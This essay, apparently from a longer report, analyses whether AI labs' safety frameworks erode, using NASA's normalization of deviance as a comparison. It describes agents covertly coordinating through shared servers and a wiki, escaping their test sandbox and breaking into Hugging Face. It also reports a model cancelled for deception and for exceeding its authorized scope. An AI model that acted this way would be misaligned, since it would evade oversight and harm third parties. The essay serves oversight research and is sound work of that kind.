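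The timing of a revision is hard to use as evidence of its cause, because competitive events and safety news are both so common. Suppose competitive events happen at random three times in a 30-day month, and safety news twice. The chance of at least one event in a given period is 1 − e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number of events in that period. A revision published on a random day would have a 75 percent chance of following a competitive event within two weeks, and a 61 percent chance of following safety news. About 46 percent of revisions would follow both. These rates are invented, but OpenAI alone launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models within one month in 2026, so they are not unrealistically high.

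Companies also choose when to publish changes to their safety rules. If staff draft a revision in March in response to a safety finding, but the company publishes it in May, just before a launch, the change may look commercially motivated. What a company learns can also lead it to loosen its rules, as when it discovers that one of its tests was useless and drops it.

Barkett and colleagues propose adding testimony from safety researchers who left their companies. Several of these researchers describe standards eroding as one release after another caused no visible harm. Their accounts could show what a company's leaders discussed before revising its safety rules. But people who resign in protest are more likely than their colleagues to think that standards have slipped.

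### The changes in order

The table lists the main changes and events from around the same time. "Halt" means a company stopped something without changing a written rule.

| Date | Change | Direction | Events close by | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Tighter | First global AI safety summit, in November | New rule |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Tighter | Google announces Gemini 12 days earlier | New rule |
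| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Tighter | AI summit in Seoul days later | New rule |
| October 2024 | Anthropic extends a testing interval from three months to six | Looser | Its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later | Open revision |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind adds security levels and a section on deceptive models | Tighter | Wider release of Gemini 2.0 the next day | Open revision |
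| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a weapons threshold and splits its AI research threshold | Tighter | No obvious event | Open revision |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause about rivals and drops a risk category | Mostly looser | Its o3 model the next day | Open revision |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows a security standard | Looser | Its Claude Opus 4 about a week later | Open revision |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds manipulation and resistance to shutdown | Tighter | Studies of models resisting shutdown | Open revision |
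| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause unilaterally | Looser, with new reporting | Internal release of Mythos Preview the same day | Open revision |
| July 2026 | OpenAI reportedly splits up its Preparedness team | Disputed | Break-in at Hugging Face; plans for a stock listing | Possible erosion |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Tighter | The same break-in; a warning about Astra's hacking ability | Halt |
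| September 2026 | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Tighter | Poor results in its own tests | Halt |
| November 2026 | Anthropic pauses general releases and delays training | Tighter | Inadequate misuse filters; stock listing 11 days earlier | Halt |

None of these is an emergency suspension. No company named a crisis, set a test requirement aside and promised to restore it later.

All four revisions that loosened a rule came within about a week of the company's own next model, counting the internal release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic released a major model only every three or four months in 2024 and 2025, so it is unlikely that both of its loosenings in those years fell so close to a launch by chance. It is unclear how Barkett and colleagues' test would classify this pattern, because a company's own launch is both a competitive event and the moment when it learns whether it can meet its rule.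 The company would revise a standard at the same time whether the standard had proved impractical or inconvenient. Google DeepMind also tightened its framework just before a wider release, so proximity to a launch does not by itself mean that a company is lowering its standards.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's first framework scored models from low to critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The scores accounted for the company's protections. OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below.

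The April 2025 version kept two levels, High and Critical, and required safeguards at each. OpenAI said the changes sharpened its focus on the most severe risks. It added AI self-improvement to the areas it tracked and said it would handle persuasion through other policies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI also no longer required tests of specially fine-tuned versions of a model unless it planned to publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). OpenAI's own summary left out this change.

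The new clause applies if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" in that case. It reasoned that the rival's system would already have made the world more dangerous, so strict safeguards on OpenAI's own model would prevent less harm. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

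This clause is close to a waiver written in advance. It has a trigger, an authority and a substitute check, and the public announcement would make it much easier to challenge than the waivers NASA issued for the O-rings. However, it has no end date, and OpenAI decides whether its own trigger has occurred. The last condition is supposed to prevent the race to the bottom that critics worried about, but it only partly does so. If two companies had the same clause, each could lower its standard to just above the other's latest one, and both standards could fall a long way in small steps.

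The clause matches what Barkett and colleagues predicted about provisions about rivals. However, OpenAI made the change openly, since it published the new text and critics could compare it with the old one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. The company then revised the policy several times. In October 2024 it doubled the time allowed between full evaluations of a model that was improving through fine-tuning, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed testing. In March 2025 it defined its thresholds more finely. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its security to prevent theft by some employees with access to its systems. Anthropic recorded this last change in its public change log, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the company had quietly weakened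 the standard just before it had to meet it.

The February 2026 revision went much further. Anthropic separated the safeguards it would adopt on its own from those it thought the whole industry should adopt, and moved many of the strictest into the second group. It would consider delaying development if it was ahead of its competitors and the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, it promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, with outside review in some cases.

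Anthropic cited both safety information and competition. The safety information was that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company could not build some of the higher safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, gave a competitive reason, telling Time magazine that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Chris Painter of METR warned in the same article that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase slowly and never set off an alarm.

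The old promise gave outsiders something specific to hold Anthropic to. After February, they had to argue about whether a risk was significant and whether Anthropic was in the lead. Anthropic's defenders can reply that an accurate account of its risks is more useful than a promise nobody expects a company to keep.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's changes mostly expanded the list of dangers its rules cover. The September 2025 version added models that manipulate people on a large scale and models that might interfere with their operators' attempts to shut them down. It also extended safety reviews to some large internal uses. The company presented these additions as a response to new research, so they are the clearest example of learning in the table.

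Google DeepMind has said that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones, which weakens its framework. OpenAI has a similar provision about rivals, but with more conditions. Google DeepMind also published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, which shows that a company can become less prompt about reporting while it strengthens its framework.

### The reported closing of OpenAI's Preparedness team

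The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI called the change streamlining, ahead of an expected stock listing. On August 18 a spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

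According to both accounts, much of the work went to senior staff in existing teams, who took responsibility for separate risks. Both also say that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on self-improving AI. They differ on whether what remained was still a team.

Critics see the change as part of a series. OpenAI had already dissolved its superalignment and AGI readiness teams, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company also disbanded that team and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Jan Leike, who led superalignment until 2024, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favor of building shiny products. TNW also presents the opposing view that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and that specialists who work beside the engineers may find problems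 sooner.

The reorganization did not revise OpenAI's safety rules, and OpenAI did not declare an emergency. If the reorganization weakened safety at all, it did so through structural secrecy. A biology team and a hacking team could each judge its own risk acceptable, with nobody below Jain responsible for considering both. In the next two months, OpenAI slowed one model and cancelled another, which gives little support to the worst interpretation.

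A disputed event like this one can also enter the data for a test like Barkett and colleagues'. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, reports the team's closing as fact. The entry is dated August 16, two days before OpenAI's denial.

### What the companies halted

The halts of 2026 differed in scope and in what would end them.

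| Halt | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Other research and product work | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, still in force on August 18 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Working safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
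| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Development of later models | None, because OpenAI cancelled the release |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | Better filters against misuse |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited use and testing | Stronger monitoring and controls |
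| Anthropic, November to January | Initial training of its next model | Work on alignment and security | Satisfactory progress by January |

OpenAI and Anthropic set these conditions themselves and decide when they have met them. Most of the conditions have no numerical threshold. "More evidence of alignment" could mean one extra test or a year of research, so an outsider could not tell whether a company had resumed too early.

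### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that a different model, the unreleased Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," although the break-in had made them more urgent.

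This counts as learning under Barkett and colleagues' test, since both reasons were new safety information. It was also partly an obligation. Forlini notes that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further protections. OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under the strictest security, while many other tasks were on hold until staff could move them to safer systems. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on whether the new protections were good enough, which OpenAI judged for itself.

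The pause led OpenAI to start running detectors on the internal activity of its most capable models during training and tests with tools. The detectors use roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity they monitor. If the system raises an alert about a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, the reverse of what Thiokol's engineers faced.

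This rule could still erode. If almost every alert turned out to be false, staff might begin to dismiss them more quickly and on less evidence. OpenAI could watch for this by recording how long each decision took and rechecking a sample of the dismissed alerts.

OpenAI dated Astra's system card September 3, 27 days after concluding that the model might be Critical. On November 17 it launched two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and rated both Critical for hacking, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The company's everyday model was now at a level of danger that had helped to stop training in August.

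That resembles the sequence Vaughan found at NASA, which ended in acceptance and a launch. But NASA kept flying with a joint it had not repaired, whereas OpenAI added isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's framework also allows it to release a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, so the rating alone is not a sign of erosion. Erosion would show if OpenAI kept applying the rating but required less protection each time.

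### The model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the company expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Jain said that it was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting what it had done.

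This is the best evidence in the table against the erosion account. The warning came from OpenAI's own tests, before the model had harmed any customer, and the company gave up a flagship product because of it. Earlier models had also deceived users at times, so OpenAI could have treated the results as familiar, as NASA's managers did with foam strikes.

In August, TNW suggested that the real test of OpenAI's new structure was whether the company would announce its next pause or someone else would discover it. The result is mixed. A newspaper reported the decision first, but Jain explained it publicly, which answers the worry that nobody had the standing to do so.

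Comparing each new model with its predecessor stops one that is clearly worse, but a series of models that were each very slightly worse might pass. It would be safer to compare each model with the best earlier result, or with a fixed maximum rate of deception.

### How GPT-6.2 reached the public

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 seven weeks after the cancellation. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers internal use, dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and has a separate page for a deception test called Blocker Deception. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for AI self-improvement and rated Sol lower. It rated both models High for biological and chemical risks and Critical for hacking. Under the framework, these ratings determine which safeguards a release needs but do not forbid it.

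One outside test led OpenAI to fix a flaw before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions with different protections. With the external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading screening, although earlier Astra models had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of protections had always refused, so the flaw was in a backup layer.

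OpenAI repaired its backup within weeks, which NASA did not do with its second O-ring. SecureBio was able to test the repaired version before release, whereas the British institute could not do so with GPT-5.5. But SecureBio examined biological risks, so its findings do not apply to the two problems that stopped GPT-6.1, deception and exceeding authorized scope. On those, the new model should be compared with GPT-6 Astra, the standard GPT-6.1 failed to reach, because improving on GPT-6.1 alone would only show that it was better than a model OpenAI had judged unfit.

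### Anthropic's three delays

Amodei's essay describes three pauses, though some news reports treated Anthropic's November 30 announcement as a single one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage on the first two. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

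In the third delay, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Customers kept access to existing models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

The release pause fits the learning account, because it followed a finding about the classifiers. The training delay is harder to classify, because it could be a response to safety concerns, public pressure or both. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident prompted it, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. The delay came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut and shortly before a new Congress that was likely to regulate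 AI. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that safety researchers had recently broken with the company and that protesters had gathered outside its headquarters.

Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) disagreed about how much the pause meant. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company was also making a sacrifice by moving researchers from building models to safety work. Nolan puts the number at more than 100, in addition to dozens who had already moved. These transfers are better evidence of commitment than the dates of the pause, because outsiders cannot know when pretraining would otherwise have begun.

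Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent on the day of the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise may have had other causes, including rumors about a breakthrough in codebreaking, but it at least counts against the assumption that caution always costs a company money. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it in the near term, but calls its standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

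### The halts and NASA's caution

An organization can halt over one danger while it gets used to another, as NASA did in 2002 with the cracked fuel lines and the foam. The halts of 2026 show that AI companies do not always put a launch first. This is consistent with the erosion account, which predicts that companies will miss the dangers they have grown used to.

The August pause looks most like NASA's behavior after an accident. It followed a public failure, led to expensive repairs and came with promises of reform. NASA stopped flying for 32 months after *Challenger*, and its reforms still faded. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, though the comparison is a little unfair because AI companies release models every few weeks and OpenAI's largest run stayed on hold for longer. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 can't be explained as a response to a public failure in the same way, but it came two months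 after the break-in, when OpenAI's staff and critics were unusually alert to models that exceeded their instructions.

A better comparison will be possible when caution becomes inconvenient again. OpenAI would then have to keep using a fifth of the monitored computing power for monitoring, and Anthropic would have to keep its 14-day wait, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as experimental. If either company reduced these measures, it should be able to name the safety finding that justified the change.

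Anthropic's record also differs from NASA's. NASA kept its rules against erosion and debris strict while its practice loosened. Anthropic loosened its written promise in February 2026, then acted more cautiously in November than the new wording clearly required. That is good conduct, but it depends on the judgment of the people now in charge. If they or their successors chose not to delay the next model, critics could not point to a broken promise.

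## The warnings before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 partly because its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models escaped from their test environment during a hacking test in July, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The damage was limited, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) warns that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

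### From the first messages to the break-in

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Its models were working as agents, each in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. OpenAI did not intend agents in separate sandboxes to communicate, but they all got software packages from the same server. On May 12, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day, and they gradually came to use the server as a message board.

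By May 26, agents had also used the server to reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw both the message board and the internet access. OpenAI describes no response.

A month later agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. On June 26 they gained administrator control of the server. The next day a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to the test and found that agents were using the server as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to be stopped.

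The agents' activity crashed the server late on July 4. Responders then discovered the administrator-level compromise, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They blocked the flaws they knew about and brought a rebuilt server online on July 6. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board. Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

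Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models only on July 20, nine days after the break-in began. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test.

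### Three decisions and Vaughan's five steps

OpenAI had three chances to change course before the break-in. The table sets them against the five steps that Vaughan found at NASA.

| Vaughan's step | Late May | June 27 | July 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal of danger | A team sees the message board and disallowed internet access | A tool detects a scan of the internal network | The server fails, and responders find that agents had taken control of it |
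| Acknowledgement | None described | Responders investigate | Responders open a security incident |
| Review | None described | They trace the scan to the test and find the message board | They examine the server |
| Acceptance | None described | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | None; staff repair the server |
| Go-ahead | Work with the models continues | The test continues | OpenAI approves a restart |

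The sequence fits June 27 well. Staff noticed a danger, investigated it, understood at least part of it and let the test continue. But NASA also used each acceptance to justify the next, as with the 0.090-inch limit on expected O-ring erosion. OpenAI reports no similar limit and no reasons for the June advice. The advice would count as normalization only if the staff thought a message board was acceptable because earlier ones had done no harm. OpenAI's account doesn't show that they knew about the one in May.

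Gradual erosion fits the July events less well, because OpenAI treated the compromise as serious and repaired the server. But the repair was too narrow. The main model in the attack had been in training while the first message board existed, so rebuilding the server erased the messages but not what the model had learned. NASA's repair after debris hit *Atlantis* in 1988 was similarly narrow.

The July repair also suggests that stopping the test on June 27 might not have been enough. OpenAI stopped its hacking tests for about two days in July, but the agents were soon communicating again. An earlier stop would probably have helped only if someone had used the time to ask why the agents were cooperating.

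The episode also lasted only about ten weeks, from the first note to July 20, while NASA lived with O-ring damage for more than four years. Normalization can still happen in a short period, because repetition matters more than time and an AI company can run tens of thousands of agents in a week. But the agents' activity could reassure only the people who saw it, and OpenAI describes just three occasions before the break-in when staff noticed something wrong.

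There may have been more such occasions. In September, US Senator Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI quoting a staff member who had told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while" (Blumenthal, 2026). Agents had also used a German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The activity stopped after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The independent researchers who uncovered it took this as evidence that employees had found out and shut the agents down.

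OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after Reuters reported it, then called it misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed. That resembles NASA's use of the label "in-family" for problems within its experience. However, OpenAI was answering criticism of its silence, not justifying another test. The case for normalization would be much stronger if internal records showed that staff in June already considered message boards familiar and harmless.

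### What OpenAI's leaders knew

OpenAI writes that in early July the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. But on-call responders had found a message board eight days before the July 5 investigation, and another team had seen one in May. Either this information had not reached the leaders, or they had not understood it. This is closer to structural secrecy than to accepted risk, because leaders cannot accept a risk they do not know about.

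The way companies divide up safety work may have contributed. Security staff handle network scans, while unexpected cooperation between agents goes to alignment researchers, who study whether models do what people intend. OpenAI acknowledges that such behavior does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories." The July problem could look like a compromised server to a security team, and the team repaired it quickly. OpenAI now plans to make unauthorized coordination between agents a reason to escalate an incident, and to specify which teams must take part and who may pause a test.

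Structural secrecy does not explain everything, because one warning apparently reached OpenAI's top executives. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report about two employees who emailed those executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

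If that account is right, the executives knew monitoring was weak and put the schedule first, which is a direct form of production pressure. The quoted passage is about monitoring in general and does not mention the message board, so OpenAI's leaders could have accepted the risk of weak monitoring without knowing what the agents were doing. Accepting that risk made them less likely to find out. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

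Marcus wants OpenAI's management replaced. This would punish them for putting the schedule first, but it would not by itself improve communication between teams. NASA replaced managers after *Challenger* and still accepted foam strikes.

### Standing exemptions for test environments

OpenAI routinely ran its hacking tests without some of the protections that customers' models have. It did not suspend any safeguards because of a crisis. The tests had what can be called a standing exemption, a lasting rule that a safeguard does not apply to a certain kind of work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models being tested as "operating under reduced safeguards".

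Part of this exemption had a good reason. OpenAI normally uses filters to block dangerous hacking requests. If it left them on during a hacking test, they would block the tasks and make the model look less capable than it was. OpenAI would then know less about which safeguards the model needed before release.

A standing exemption, unlike most emergency waivers, never comes up for renewal. Without that occasion for review, safety depended on the substitute protection, the isolated test environment. On July 5 OpenAI learned that agents had compromised a server that helped isolate the environment, and two days later it resumed the tests with the filters still off.

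OpenAI could have let the exemption keep the filters off only while the isolation held. The exemption would then have lapsed on July 5, and someone would have had to show that the environment was secure again before the tests restarted. Checking the repaired flaws would not have been enough, because the agents got out the second time through a flaw that nobody had known about.

The justification for leaving out the filters did not apply to some of the other missing safeguards. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of its internal coding agents, but it had concentrated on those agents rather than on research work such as these tests. A monitor that only reads and raises alerts need not change a model's score. The agents in these tests also lacked the instructions that tell OpenAI's commercial coding agents to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after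 the incident, adding the production instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. If OpenAI can show that these additions do not change the test scores, it has little reason to leave them out.

A standing exemption can also become more dangerous without anyone changing it. Switching off a model's filters carries little risk when the model is weak, but much more once it can attack real systems. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat "at the time", but that understanding was arguably out of date by July. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August essay on earlier incidents, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed in April that Mythos Preview had broken out of its sandbox.

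Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Similar failures at three companies suggest that the way the industry sets up these tests matters, as well as OpenAI's culture.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the July message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

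They could say much less about the warnings. They saw one transcript from before the server was rebuilt, in which an agent discovered a message board on June 26, so the board was already in use the day before the alert. The behavior returned quickly. The first agents in their records started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and some were exchanging messages by 17:00 the next day, 20 hours later.

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and almost all the data came from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the May events, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators also did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, which is the question that matters most for normalization.

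The public account of the three decisions therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The Rogers Commission could ask Mulloy what he thought a launch constraint meant and why he had waived it, but Wijk and colleagues had no comparable mandate to examine why the on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgments while drafting and editing.

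David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that evaluators' dependence on companies for access was a concern here too. A later dispute added to such concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October, including two who had worked on the investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now hesitate to share bad news, which would worsen structural secrecy.

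### The case for an ordinary security failure

A simpler explanation is that a fast-growing company had poor security. Many workloads shared one server and one credential, and staff misjudged an alert and fixed only the vulnerabilities they had found. Companies outside the AI industry make the same mistakes, which can be explained without a theory of organizational culture.

Evidence beyond the incident itself gives this view some support. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report, says that independent researchers found separate flaws exposing employees' messages, OpenAI's code and ChatGPT users' conversations. OpenAI at first dismissed them. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, said this was to be expected from a research lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating rivals than about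 protecting its infrastructure. OpenAI's own list of lessons includes standard advice, such as giving each system only the access it needs and separating networks.

In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the agent had "not gone rogue" and had simply cheated on the task it was given. This usefully corrects some of the headlines, but it concerns the model and does not explain why people let the test continue.

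Poor security explains the break-in better than it explains how OpenAI handled the warnings. A more secure server would have slowed the agents down, but it would not have helped OpenAI's leaders learn what the team saw in May. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

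OpenAI admits that "with the benefit of hindsight," some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for June 27 than for May, because the responders identified both the message board and the route through the network that day. Their notes could help distinguish between the explanations. If they simply misjudged an unfamiliar alert, the notes would probably not mention earlier cases. If they wrote that agents often did this and it had never mattered, that would suggest normalization. Evidence that they were worried but did not know whom to tell would suggest structural secrecy.
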